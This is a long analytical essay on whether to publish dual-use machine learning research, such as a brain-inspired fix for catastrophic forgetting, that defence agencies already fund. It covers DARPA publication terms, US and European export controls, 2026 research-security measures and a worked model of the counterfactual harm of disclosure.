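# Publishing dual-use machine learning research that defence agencies already fund

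## The question and the terms it needs

Dual-use research produces results that can serve both beneficial or civilian ends and harmful or military ones. Many machine learning methods fit that description, and defence agencies pay universities and companies to develop some of them. A researcher with a new idea in one of these areas must decide whether to publish it, and in what form. Nuclear scientists, biologists and cryptographers have long worked on norms for such decisions. Machine learning researchers started later, and Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, found no agreement about what AI researchers owe the public when they publish.

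### An invented case

In this invented case, a researcher outside government has an idea from neuroscience that would let an AI model keep learning after its initial training without losing the skills it already has. A defence agency she has no connection with publicly funds work on the same problem. Should she publish the idea, talk about it informally, tell only some people, or say nothing?

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training on new material changes the same weights that hold the old, so the network can lose what it learned earlier. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks*, measured it on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. They taught the model to recognise 40 kinds of relation in text, such as a person's city of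 death, in eight successive batches. In one run, the model answered 97.5% of the questions on the first batch correctly just after learning it, but none of them after training on the second batch.

Their remedy borrows from the hippocampus, a brain structure that, on one account, keeps an index of where memories lie while the cortex holds the memories. After each batch, it records which input patterns the network has been responding to, and during later training it limits weight changes that would disturb them. Average accuracy after all eight batches rose from about 38% to about 77%. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models*, used a different idea from the brain and confined each new round of learning to a small subset of the weights. Both teams described their methods openly.

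An idea of this kind is capability-relevant, meaning that AI systems will be able to do more if it works, whereas some other research only makes them safer or better understood. A model that keeps learning while in use, without forgetting, would help both a hospital that changes its drug list and an army that meets an unfamiliar vehicle.

### What "dual-use" means

*Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) traces the term "dual use" to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which coined it in the 1990s for technologies that underlay weapons of mass destruction but also had peaceful uses. Export-control officials now use it for technology with both civilian and military uses. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, a summary of European Union law, gives "dual-use items" this meaning and includes software among them. Others use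 the term more broadly for work with a good intended use and a possible harmful one, whether or not the military is involved. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) links this broader meaning to availability, because criminals as well as armies can misuse a language tool that anyone can obtain.

US biosecurity policy used a broader definition. In a policy for the life sciences, the United States Government (2024) defined dual-use research as legitimate research whose products could serve benevolent or harmful purposes. That covers an enormous amount of biology, so officials applied their controls to a much smaller class called "dual use research of concern", meaning work whose results someone could foreseeably turn to serious harm "with no, or only minor, modification". In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) replaced this policy with one on dangerous gain-of-function research,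 meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous. The new policy does not define dual-use research, so it provides no current official definition that suits machine learning. It also does not prohibit purely computational work unless that work involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern.

Language technology researchers disagree about what "dual use" means. Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *Thorny Roses*, define it narrowly, as the malicious reuse of work that its makers created without harmful intent. *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (2025) uses a broader definition that includes unintended consequences. The narrow definition may leave out much of what defence agencies do, because Kaffee and colleagues exclude "sanction", violence that those in power regard as justified. A government's lawful use of a language model in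 war may therefore not count as harm. Yet some respondents to Kaffee and colleagues' survey listed military applications among the harms they foresaw.

A working definition has to keep both distinctions, civilian or military and beneficial or harmful, because one does not determine the other. Righetti and Boulanin point out that military use is not necessarily misuse. A model that helps an army medic sort the wounded is military and beneficial, while one that writes fraudulent emails is civilian and harmful.

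### Why the label fits machine learning badly

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that AI is dual-use "in the same sense that human intelligence is". Delivering parcels by drone takes much the same abilities as delivering explosives. General methods are a more extreme case, since a technique that keeps a model from forgetting does not depend on what the model is learning. Nearly every such method is therefore dual-use, so the label doesn't help a researcher decide which ideas deserve special handling. If she took it as a reason not to publish, she would have to withhold almost all her work.

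The dual-use label is more informative for research close to application. Righetti and Boulanin note that research on robot swarms offers malicious actors more than research on surgical robots does, and that a theoretical paper takes more effort to misuse than a mature software package. These differences are matters of degree, as is the old American test of "minor modification", which remains instructive even though the policy is no longer in force. The researcher's untested idea is plainly dual-use, but nobody could use it to cause serious harm with only a minor modification. Someone might be able to do so with a finished, well-documented system.

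People in the field may accept the concept of dual use more readily than they act on it. Of the 48 language researchers and practitioners who completed the survey by Kaffee and colleagues, 77% called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, and 46% thought about it often or always, but almost a third took no steps against misuse. The sample is small, self-selected and mostly European and North American, so these results are only suggestive.

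### Three senses of "defence-relevant"

Someone who calls her idea defence-relevant could mean that a defence body funds such work, could use the idea, or already has it, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Funding is the easiest to establish, because agencies announce it. Shephard Media's *SRI to develop continuously learning AI* reports that DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, paid the research institute SRI to develop continual learning based on biological memory. DARPA now also funds university-led projects through a programme named AI Forge. Such funding shows that an agency wants something, not that it has obtained it, and may even suggest that it has not. ExecutiveGov reported that Hava Siegelmann, who managed the programme that paid SRI, said DARPA was looking for "paradigm-changing approaches" and not incremental improvements, which suggests that the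 agency was not satisfied with existing approaches.

A lack of defence money does not rule out military interest either. Jiang and colleagues thank only city, provincial and national science funders, but one of the researchers gives as an address the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons. That address does not establish a military purpose.

Potential military use is so common that it does little to distinguish one piece of research from another. Righetti and Boulanin cite ROS, robot software that its developers intended for civilian purposes and that now supports military robots too. Ukrainian manufacturers build attack drones on Betaflight, an open-source flight controller. Both the American and the Chinese military reportedly use Meta's Llama models.

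Possession is the hardest claim to check from outside, because an agency can classify what it has. The claim is also ambiguous, since an agency may have some remedy for forgetting without having hers, and it certainly has access to the one that Kim and Choi published. A funding announcement is not enough to show that an agency already has what it is funding.

### What there is to disclose, and how

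Crootof quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who observed that a project can be open about its science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities or plans, among other things. If the researcher develops her idea, she could publish each of these separately.

| What she releases | In the example | What a capable reader gains |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of a result | A statement that a model has learned many tasks in a row and kept the early ones | Knowledge that the problem has a solution |
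| High-level idea | A few sentences on the brain mechanism and its counterpart in the network | A direction in which to search |
| Detailed method | Equations, settings and the variants that failed | Enough for a skilled team to rebuild it |
| Code | The training program | A working version without the rebuilding |
| Data | The training material and the tests | A way to check the result or repeat the training |
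| Trained weights | The finished model | The capability itself, with no need to train |

The gap between the idea and the method varies from case to case, and Kim and Choi's experiments give one measurement of it. Their idea is to index where old knowledge lies and protect it there. A team that had only this sentence might restrain only the gradient, the signal that sets which way each weight should move. Kim and Choi tried that and found that the optimiser, the routine that turns the gradient into actual changes, partly undoes the restraint. Final accuracy was 9.4 percentage points lower than when they restrained the optimiser's output as well. When they restrained only the output, accuracy was 15.2 points lower than with both. Both incomplete versions still kept more than half of the full method's 36.5-point advantage over ordinary training. This suggests that the high-level idea can provide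 much of the benefit, though these versions also contained many details that a reader of one sentence would lack.

The researcher can release any combination of these parts, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it released a small version of its language model GPT-2 without the training code. She can also choose the channel. A paper takes months and gives specialists enough detail to check the claim. A forum post can go out the same afternoon, often with only the high-level idea, and anyone may read it. A talk reaches the people in the room and whoever later sees the slides, and the speaker may reveal more than planned when answering questions. In a private conversation she chooses the listener but can't control whom the listener tells. A grant application to the defence agency also discloses the idea, since the agency's staff and reviewers will read it before the public does.

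Righetti and Boulanin treat form and audience as part of the risk because they affect who can obtain the work and how much skill it would take to misuse it. Whichever channel a researcher uses, she can add to a disclosure later but cannot take it back. Crootof makes this point about research release in general. Copying can also be quick. Brundage and colleagues observed in 2018 that other teams reproduced many new algorithms within days or weeks.

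### Publishing, doing the research and taking the money

Arguments about military research often conflate three choices: whether to do the work, whether to accept defence money for it, and whether to publish the result. The survey by Kaffee and colleagues shows why they need separating. Among respondents who tried to prevent misuse, the most common step was to choose tasks that seemed hard to misuse, which is a decision about what to study. Others controlled what they released by limiting access to their results.

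The researcher could refuse defence money on principle and still publish everything, in which case the agency would get her results for free. She could accept the money and still publish, because US policy recognises a category of fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. She could also do the work and keep it to herself, or not pursue the idea at all. An objection to working for an army is a reason to decline a contract, but it is little help in deciding whether to post an idea online.

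A researcher's early choices can limit her later choice about whether to publish. A defence contract may require prepublication review, in which the funder checks a paper before it becomes public. Once students and colleagues have worked on the result, keeping it secret no longer depends on her alone.

### What bears on her decision

Part of the answer may be legal, since grant terms and export rules can restrict what the researcher releases. The answer also depends on counterfactual impact, the difference her disclosure makes compared with what would have happened without it. Moral responsibility is a separate matter, because she may have to answer for a contribution even if others would have made it. The case for openness depends on what other people can check, build and learn once the work is public.

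The case against publishing includes information hazards, the risks that arise when true information leads or enables someone to cause harm. Advocates of differential technological development would have a researcher ask whether the idea speeds up protective technologies or dangerous ones. The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for release to happen too often when any one of many people can release something alone, because the most optimistic of them decides.

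She also has options between full publication and silence. Staged release means publishing in steps and reviewing the effects between them. Responsible disclosure means first telling those who can reduce a danger, and telling the public later or in part. In her case, the government that could reduce the danger may also want the capability.

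## What defence funders allow researchers to publish

Whether defence-funded researchers can publish depends on the terms of their award, not on the funding alone. A university team with a DARPA award for fundamental research can normally publish without asking the agency first, while a company working for DARPA on a related problem may need written approval before it shares its findings outside the project. These terms go back to a Cold War directive.

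### The 1985 directive

Ronald Reagan's administration issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) in September 1985. Officials feared that the Soviet Union was gathering American technology through open science, although a National Academy of Sciences panel had reported in 1982 that universities accounted for very little of the loss. The directive contains the official definition of fundamental research, which covers basic and applied work in science and engineering. It excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production, because companies and governments ordinarily restrict those results.

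The directive says that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and that any control required for national security should be through classification. An official who thinks a university result is too sensitive to publish should therefore make a formal decision to classify it rather than press the researchers to keep quiet. In March 2026, lawyers writing on the legal commentary site Mondaq described the directive as still current but under growing pressure from worries about China.

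The definition of fundamental research is partly circular. Research counts as fundamental because scientists ordinarily publish its results, so a funder can take a project out of the category by restricting publication. The directive therefore gives universities a strong default in favour of publication, but they can sign it away. It also concerns only American security. Nobody applying the definition has to ask whether a result could help a fraudster or make AI systems harder to control, so classing research as "fundamental" is no evidence that it is safe to publish.

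### Budget categories 6.1, 6.2 and 6.3

The Pentagon sorts its research spending into numbered categories by how close the work is to use. Category 6.1 is basic research, 6.2 is applied research and 6.3 is advanced technology development, in which teams build and test components or prototypes. The Department of War (2026), the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025, takes its definitions of basic and applied research from the Frascati Manual, an international handbook on research statistics. Basic research seeks new knowledge of the foundations of phenomena, while applied research seeks new knowledge for a specific practical objective.

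Work on catastrophic forgetting could fall into any of the three categories. A theory of why networks lose old skills would be 6.1. A project to keep a satellite image classifier accurate as the landscape changes with the seasons would be 6.2, and installing that classifier on an aircraft and flying it would be 6.3.

In a 2010 memorandum applying the directive to these budget numbers, Ashton Carter, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, told officials to treat 6.1 research as fundamental whoever performs it, and 6.2 research as fundamental when a university performs it on campus, with rare exceptions. Applied research in a company's laboratory is not presumed fundamental, and 6.3 work usually comes with restrictions. The budget number is therefore a useful first indication of whether researchers can publish their results, but this ultimately depends on the terms of the award.

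### DARPA's terms

DARPA promises that its fundamental research awards "will be free from publication restrictions, export controls and citizenship requirements", with two exceptions. The first covers rare cases in which the work is highly likely to reveal how military systems perform, or to reveal manufacturing technologies that are unique and critical to defence. A general method for continual learning would not normally fall under this exception, but a paper reporting how well the method worked on a particular radar might. The second applies when control is "necessary for national security reasons", and the promise is somewhat less firm because DARPA does not spell out what makes control necessary.

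For all other awards, DARPA inserts a clause that forbids the team to publish or disseminate information developed under the award "without prior written approval of DARPA's Public Release Center". The team may share information only internally and with its sub-awardees, the organisations to which it passes part of the work and the money. A researcher would breach the clause even by explaining an unpublished result to a friend at another university. DARPA also reviews each of the team's technical reports before distribution to decide who may receive it. These restrictions do not make the work classified, and DARPA can approve its release.

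The government decides which terms applicants get. DARPA's *Defense Sciences Office (DSO) Office-wide BAA* (2026), a general call for proposals issued on 28 August, asks each applicant to explain whether the proposed research is fundamental, but reserves the decision to the government's "sole discretion". DARPA also says it cannot yet tell whether the resulting research will be fundamental and may fund both kinds. Its standard text for grants and cooperative agreements, last updated in July 2025, is less guarded. There DARPA expects that fundamental research can meet a programme's goals and does not anticipate publication restrictions on such awards. The two texts are compatible because the standard text covers only awards that DARPA has already accepted as fundamental. If they ever conflict, the call for proposals takes precedence.

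If DARPA is interested in a proposal that goes beyond fundamental research, it either works with the applicants to bring the project back within the definition or has them agree to restrictions, according to the standard text. This negotiation probably affects researchers' freedom to publish more than anything that happens later, because it takes place before there are any results, when they know least about what they may want to disclose and most want the money.

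Many universities receive defence money through a company that holds the main contract. The company's part can be restricted while the university's part is fundamental research, or the other way round. DARPA agrees not to restrict a subcontractor's unclassified work once the main contractor and the university have determined that it is fundamental research and the contracting office has certified this. The main applicant has to argue in the proposal that the work is fundamental, so a university that leaves this to its partner could end up bound by the company's terms.

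Some programmes may require openness rather than just permit it. CLARA, a DARPA programme that combines machine learning with automated reasoning, reportedly requires its teams to release their software as open source. If so, a team that applies for the funding would also be deciding to publish its code.

### What a university team must do

DARPA's instructions on public release appear contradictory. DARPA exempts papers on unclassified fundamental research from prepublication review, but under a later heading that covers both fundamental and non-fundamental research, it asks awardees to submit a request for "all material intended for open publication".

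The exemption probably holds for papers, and the request for everything else. The exemption is the more specific of the two rules, and DARPA bases it on a standing department instruction about scientific papers. The August call for proposals supports this reading, because in it DARPA says it will write publication requirements into awards for non-fundamental research and mentions none for fundamental research. But the signed award counts for more than a web page, so a team should check it for a publication clause and, if the wording leaves any doubt, ask the programme manager in writing before its first paper is due.

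On this reading, the rules for different kinds of material are as follows.

| Material | Fundamental research award | Other award |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific paper | No approval needed | Written approval first |
| Talk presenting that paper at a conference | Probably no approval needed | Written approval first |
| Forum post or project website | Unclear, so a request is the cautious course | Written approval first |
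| Press release or other publicity | Approval always needed | Written approval first |
| Conversation with an outside colleague | No approval needed | Written approval first |

The uncertain entries arise because DARPA exempts "papers" from review but defines the information it reviews broadly enough to include speeches, presentations and website content. As a result, a forum post that outlines a high-level idea in a few sentences may need more clearance than the paper containing the equations.

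A team that needs approval must send its request at least three weeks before the planned release, with a plain description of about 30 words and the name of the programme manager. Everything except peer-reviewed journal articles must carry a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' and not necessarily DARPA's. Machine learning researchers mostly publish through preprints and conferences, so they should probably include the disclaimer routinely.

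None of these rules binds the researcher in the invented case, because DARPA's publication terms are contractual and she has no contract. Even if she later won a restricted award, the clause would cover information developed under that award, not an idea she had already made public. She would, however, need to decide before signing what she wanted to disclose.

### Export controls and how researchers lose the exclusion

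Export law can apply to a researcher even without a contract. American rules on dual-use technology cover information as well as goods, and explaining controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, known as a "deemed export". A professor could in principle need a licence to train a foreign doctoral student.

Lawyers writing on Mondaq explain that the dual-use controls do not cover technology that arises during or results from fundamental research, provided it is intended for publication. A team doing such research can generally work even with nationals of countries that worry the US government. The team loses this protection if it accepts restrictions on its research for national-security or proprietary reasons. It may then need a licence, depending on the technology, the recipient's nationality and institution, and how the recipient will use the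 technology.

A publication clause can therefore restrict who works on a project as well as delay its papers. If a university signs a contract that lets a defence agency block papers about a new training method, and the method falls under export controls, the university may also have to keep some of its own students off the project. Proprietary restrictions imposed by a private company can have the same effect.

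Under the Export Administration Regulations, research can keep the fundamental research exclusion even if a sponsor checks that a paper does not reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied, or if publication is briefly delayed to protect patent rights. The exclusion covers only what the research produces, so any controlled technology that a defence contractor gives a university to start from stays controlled.

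Under the regulations, research counts as "intended to be published" to the extent that the researchers are free to publish it without restriction. A researcher who holds a result back for a few months because she worries about misuse has therefore probably kept the exclusion, since nobody else can stop her from publishing. A binding agreement to keep the result confidential would weaken her position. Anyone who wants to share a sensitive result privately with colleagues abroad should take legal advice before signing such an agreement, even if it is meant only for safety.

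The European Union and the United Kingdom protect less research in this way. Their control lists exempt information in the public domain and "basic scientific research", defined as work not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim, whereas the American exclusion also covers applied research. Adapting a continual-learning method to a particular sensor might therefore be exempt in the United States but not in Europe. Most general machine learning methods are not on the control lists, so the difference matters mainly for military-related applied work. In the United Kingdom, the Export Control Act 2002 also prevents ministers from restricting communication in the ordinary course of scientific research, or the making of information generally available to the public, unless the restriction is necessary.

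### What changed in 2026

American research-security policy tightened considerably in 2026, but the new measures concern who researchers work with. None of them adds a rule against publishing fundamental research.

The year's measures began in January, when Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, announced new protections for the research it funds in *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*. He named foreign influence and theft of intellectual property as the threats. In *ICYMI New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations*, the House Select Committee on China claimed credit for the measures and cited its own investigation of September 2025. The committee, which was campaigning for restrictions at the time, had counted about 1,400 papers published over two years in collaboration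 with Chinese organisations, more than 700 of them with partners linked to China's defence research and industry. It objected to the choice of co-authors, not to the publication of the research.

In March the Department of War issued a new version of its decision matrix, a table that officials use to judge the foreign ties of the people named in a proposal. According to *Department of Defense (DoW) Updated Risk Matrix*, a University of Illinois notice to its researchers, the new version took effect by 8 May and made more substantial changes than earlier versions. Officials consider participation in foreign talent-recruitment programmes, funding, patents, and ties to organisations on any of more than a dozen government lists. Some findings rule out an award, while others require steps to reduce the risk, called "mitigation", which officials decide case by case.

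The continual-learning paper by Jiang and colleagues lists an address for one researcher at the China Academy of Engineering Physics. The academy appears in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, a register of foreign institutions that the department considers a threat to the research it funds. An American professor who had written a paper with that researcher in the past five years could still win a defence award, but she would have to accept mitigation. The matrix expressly forbids rejecting a proposal because of co-authorship alone. The department could not fund a project she carried out with the academy unless an assistant secretary granted a waiver. It also could not fund work that used the academy's equipment. No rule would apply if she only read the paper and built on it, and the academy's staff would be equally free to read her papers.

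This example also shows the limits of the policy. Restrictions on collaborators can reduce the transfer of training, equipment and unwritten know-how, but they do not stop a listed institution from using a published method.

The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy*, published in August 2026, makes AI and autonomy one of three priority areas for military advantage, but its research-security measures do not include limits on AI publications. The measures are to track who receives federal research money, directly or indirectly, vet proposals automatically, monitor some funded projects continuously and deny fundamental research funding to high-risk organisations, including listed Chinese military companies. The strategy also calls for more counter-intelligence support, for cybersecurity guidelines and for agencies to roll back over-classification that needlessly keeps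 people out of national-security work.

In August the department also ordered 30 universities to audit their foreign collaborations and assess the exposure of sensitive or export-controlled research. They had to report to the Department of War by the end of the month or risk losing eligibility for federal research funds. In October the department announced that all 30 had complied and had taken more than 80 "termination-related actions" between them, according to Military Times' *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (2026). Some universities had also cut ties with organisations that were not on the list. The department did not name all 30 universities or describe the individual partnerships, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the partnerships posed a real risk to military research.

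Such precautionary cuts suggest how rules about collaborators might affect publication. Officials search papers for co-authors and acknowledgements when they assess an applicant, and an author who knows this may avoid a joint paper that the rules would allow. Nobody has shown how often this happens. It would affect whom researchers publish with much more than what they disclose.

According to the article on Mondaq, a draft amendment to the defence authorisation act for 2026 would have made universities track former researchers who had worked on Pentagon-funded research relating to export-controlled items, and report any later work they did for foreign organisations of concern. The amendment, which Congress did not adopt, would not have restricted what these researchers published.

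In a similar move, the British government told universities in September 2026 to end their work with the China General Technology Research Institute, Military Times reports. British security services suspect that the institute is a cover for Chinese spying, which Beijing denies.

A researcher who publishes fundamental work in a field that DARPA funds is not defying government policy, because the government has chosen to leave such work open by default. That choice does not show that American officials consider open publication of machine learning research safe. They may think that openness benefits the United States more than its rivals, or that controls on papers would be unworkable, and neither reason is much evidence about the risk of any particular idea.

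### What an outsider can infer

The publication rules affect what anyone outside an agency can learn about its progress. Fundamental research awards produce papers that usually acknowledge the funder and describe the method. Outsiders can compare the results with other published work and form a reasonable view of how far that part of the programme has got. For restricted awards, the public may see only an announcement, a company press release that DARPA has approved, and a line in the budget.

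The budget line gives outsiders a rough idea of the stage of the work. The Pentagon gives each funded activity a programme element number, which begins with 0601 for basic research, 0602 for applied research and 0603 for advanced technology development. If funding moves from an 0601 line to an 0603 line, officials probably think an idea is ready for prototypes. Outsiders can't tell from the budget line whether the prototypes work, and a single line often funds many unrelated projects.

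DARPA also promises to state in each science and technology solicitation and award announcement whether the work is fundamental. This helps with programmes that have a settled plan, but the Defense Sciences Office left the question open in its August call, so an outsider would have to check the individual awards made under it.

Even when a programme produces many papers, its most important results can remain unpublished. A university may publish a new method for continual learning while the main contractor tests it on military equipment under a publication restriction. Outsiders would then know how the method performs on standard benchmarks but not in a vehicle or an aircraft. The agency therefore has at least the published results, and could have much more or nothing more.

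A lack of papers is even harder to interpret. If a programme announced two years ago has published nothing, the approach may have failed, the papers may be in peer review, a company may be protecting a product, or DARPA may have refused to release the results, and an outsider cannot tell which. A researcher who learns that DARPA is funding work on catastrophic forgetting can check whether the awards are for fundamental research and read whatever the teams have published. If she finds only a budget line, she has learned little beyond what the funding announcement told her.

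## How much difference disclosure makes when the work is already funded

Suppose the researcher in the invented case learns that a defence agency pays several teams to stop neural networks from forgetting. She may conclude that publishing her own idea can do little harm, since the people most likely to put it to military use are already working on the problem. Her conclusion is only about how much difference publishing would make, not about whether she would be to blame for any harm.

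### The argument from existing funding

Her reasoning has four steps:

1. A capable body already funds work on this problem.
2. So that body has the idea, or soon will.
3. So publishing the idea gives that body nothing.
4. So publishing the idea does no harm.

Defence agencies' funding for the work is usually a matter of public record, but it doesn't mean they already have the method a paper would disclose. Even a funded team that succeeds might do so by storing old training examples and retraining the network on them, and never think of a method that needs no stored examples.

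Step 3 is more plausible, but an organisation can have an idea without knowing how well it works. If the funded team had her idea on a list of thirty candidates, it could learn from her paper which one works and perhaps which settings to avoid, and so save months of testing.

The largest gap is in step 4, which generalises from one body to everybody. If the agency has the idea and keeps it secret, foreign laboratories, companies, criminals and other universities still lack it. A summary of writing on information hazards by Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with humanity's long-term future, uses the term "counterfactual rarity" for how few other people have a piece of information or will soon have it anyway. One of the posts it summarises argues that many criminals and terrorists are not especially capable and could learn from someone else an insight they would never have reached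 themselves. The post is answering the claim that a capable wrongdoer would work the idea out alone.

Publication can also change what people work on. The economists Hill and Stein argue in *Race to the Bottom* that the projects with the highest scientific potential attract the most entrants. A paper showing that a memory mechanism from the brain works in a language model could bring in teams that would otherwise study something else. The agency's funding announcement has already advertised the problem of forgetting, so her paper would draw little more attention to the problem, but it would direct people towards a particular solution.

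### Putting numbers on the difference

Step 4 asks whether publication does harm at all. It is more useful to ask, for each actor, how much sooner it would have the idea if she published, and how much harm it would do in each of those extra months. The added harm is the sum over all the actors:

**added harm = Σ (months by which publication advances the actor) × (harm per month in that actor's hands)**

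An actor's advance is the number of months from when publication gives it the idea to when it would have had the idea anyway. If it would have had the idea sooner without the publication, the advance is zero.

The following numbers are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary. Publication reaches everyone by month 2.

| Actor | Month it would have the idea anyway | Months gained | Harm per month | Added harm |
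|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign laboratory | 24 | 22 | 3 | 66 |
| Open research community | 12 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Funded team, if it already has the idea | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Funded team, if it does not | 18 | 16 | 1 | 16 |

Publishing adds 66 + 5 = 71 units of harm if the funded team already has the idea, and 87 units if the team would otherwise have needed until month 18 to get it. The harm from publishing is therefore 16 units, or about 18%, lower when the team already has the idea.

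She can't tell from outside whether the funded team has the idea, but in this example it hardly matters, because the total lies between 71 and 87 units either way. A mistake about the foreign laboratory would matter more. If that laboratory would have had the idea at month 12 instead of month 24, its share would fall from 66 units to 30. That 36-unit difference is more than twice the 16 units that depend on the funded team, so she would do better to read the foreign laboratory's papers than to search the Pentagon's budget.

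### When the argument succeeds

The argument holds if the funded team is the only actor that matters. With the other two weights set to zero, publication adds 16 units if the team lacks the idea and nothing if the team has it. The team could be the only one that matters for a method that only works with a sensor one agency owns, but this is unlikely for a general training method.

The argument also comes close to working if the funded team would do far more harm with the idea than anyone else. With the other numbers unchanged, the team's already having the idea removes half of the harm publishing would add once the team's weight reaches about 4.4, and nine-tenths once it reaches about 40. At a weight of 40, she would have to think a month in the agency's hands roughly thirteen times as harmful as a month in the foreign laboratory's. Someone who mainly objects to her own government's wars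 might think so. But she would then need to be very sure of step 2, because if the agency did not have the idea, publishing would add 711 units of harm instead of 71.

The argument can also succeed because other people would soon have published the idea. The open research community publishes what it finds, but the table unrealistically treats the actors as isolated from one another. If that community found the idea at month 12 and its paper reached everyone else by month 14, the researcher's earlier disclosure would give the foreign laboratory the idea only 12 months sooner. The total would fall from 71 to 41 units if the funded team already had the idea, and from 87 to 53 if it did not.

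The funded team might publish too, especially if it has a fundamental research award. If its paper would have reached everyone by month 8, the researcher's disclosure at month 2 would give the foreign laboratory and the open community the idea six months earlier, and add 21 units. A team with a restricted award could keep the idea to itself, in which case the total would stay at 41.

The argument from funding is therefore weaker when the funded research is secret than when it is open. People who say that the military "surely has it already" usually have a secret programme in mind, so they are relying on the argument in the case where it is weaker.

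The formula makes simplifications that could mislead her. It assumes that the idea works, so if an untested idea has a one-in-ten chance of working, she should divide both the harm and the benefits by ten. It also assumes that the harm stops once an actor would have had the idea anyway, but a laboratory with a two-year lead might use the time to make further discoveries whose effects outlast the lead. The weights may depend on one another, since a fraudster can do less with a new method if banks have it at the same time. The formula counts only harm, so a full comparison would need a second sum for the good that each actor would do with the extra months.

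### How soon other people find the same idea

Studies of repeated discovery give some indication of when an actor would have had an idea if its first discoverer had kept quiet, though nobody can observe this directly. The sociologist Robert Merton collected 264 cases of people independently making the same discovery, which he called "multiples". His explanation, which *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) traces back to Francis Bacon, is that knowledge accumulates, scientists talk to each other and they use similar methods, so once the ingredients of a discovery exist, somebody will put them together. Merton (1963) complained that scholars kept rediscovering this theory without developing it.

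In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) used citation data to test whether scientific breakthroughs are inevitable. They studied 12,564 influential papers from 1900 to 2020 that had each displaced an earlier paper, meaning that later authors tended to cite the new paper without the old one. They treated papers that displaced the same predecessor as versions of one discovery. For example, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each reformulated Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems in the 1930s. Li, Lin and Wu conclude that breakthroughs are rare but inevitable under the right intellectual conditions.

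That conclusion only partly supports step 2, because Li and colleagues did not measure how long rediscovery takes. They also write that funding, infrastructure and collaboration shape how and when breakthroughs happen, and the formula depends on the timing. Merton had modelled multiples with a Poisson distribution, which describes chance events that occur at a common average rate. Li and colleagues' other main finding is that the distribution has a long tail, both in their own data and in three other collections: people find a few ideas many times and most ideas only a few times. This is a further reason for caution, because the researcher would learn little about her own idea from an average rate.

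Some apparent multiple discoveries are not independent. In *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), 64 of 80 checked papers qualified as simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of those cases the same authors had spread one finding over several publications, which left only 34 independent cases. These figures do not show how often discoveries recur, because researchers had chosen the papers to test a method for finding simultaneous discoveries. It can also be unclear whether two people discovered the same thing. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* repeats this doubt about energy conservation, a standard example of multiple discovery.

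Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, come closer to measuring the interval. They studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and must upload each result to a shared database before publishing it. The database keeps the result confidential until publication, usually for two to six months. If two teams upload the same structure during that window, neither can have copied the other. In one such race, a team in Irvine, California, uploaded its structure on 27 March 2013, and a team in Leiden uploaded a nearly identical one a week later. The Leiden team had collected its data seven months earlier than the Irvine team, but the Irvine team published first.

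Such near-ties were uncommon. Hill and Stein found 1,611 races among 67,297 projects between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of the total. They also asked 822 structural biologists how likely a rival was to publish first after they had submitted a paper. The average guess was 27%, but the true figure was about 3%. A researcher who assumes that a funded team must be about to reach her idea could be overestimating the competition in the same way.

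The 5% figure covers only teams that finished within months of each other. It leaves out rivals who were a year behind, and a year is a short time in the formula. Structural biology is also unusual because each protein has one correct structure, which may take many months or years to solve. Machine learning experiments are often quicker, and more than one method may solve a problem. For example, if either Kim and Choi or Jiang and colleagues had not published, readers would still have had a brain-inspired remedy for forgetting, though a different one.

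Competition shortens the interval, but perhaps not by much. *Scientists Don't Want to Get Scooped—and It's Hurting Science*, a Kellogg Insight article on Hill and Stein's work, reports that scientists in the most competitive protein races uploaded their results two months faster than those working on lower-priority proteins. Hill and Stein also found that teams sometimes changed their projects after losing a race they had not yet finished. These teams spent longer on their work, studied more of what the protein does and were more likely to use the winner's structure to help solve their own. So a rival may use a published result in a different project from the one it would otherwise have finished.

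At the other extreme, some ideas take decades to be rediscovered. *Re-inventing Willis* lists several, including a mathematical process that Yule described in 1925, Fermi in 1949, and Huberman and Adamic in 1999. Yule's work was public all that time, so publishing an idea doesn't always get it to the people who could use it. The example's assumption that everyone has the idea by month 2 is therefore too pessimistic for an obscure paper or forum post.

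The researcher can place her own idea between these extremes by using the factors in Nonlinear's summary: how much specialised knowledge the idea requires, how counterintuitive it is, and how strong the incentives are to look for it. Defence funding strengthens the incentives. If her idea combines two well-known machine learning techniques, several teams will probably try it within a year, but if it depends on a little-read finding about the hippocampus, another team could take much longer to find it, even with funding.

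### How quickly followers catch up in AI

AI has a more direct measure of delay, although it applies to whole models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, with the best closed models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better than that day's best open model. The average delay was four months. When it required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the delay was six months.

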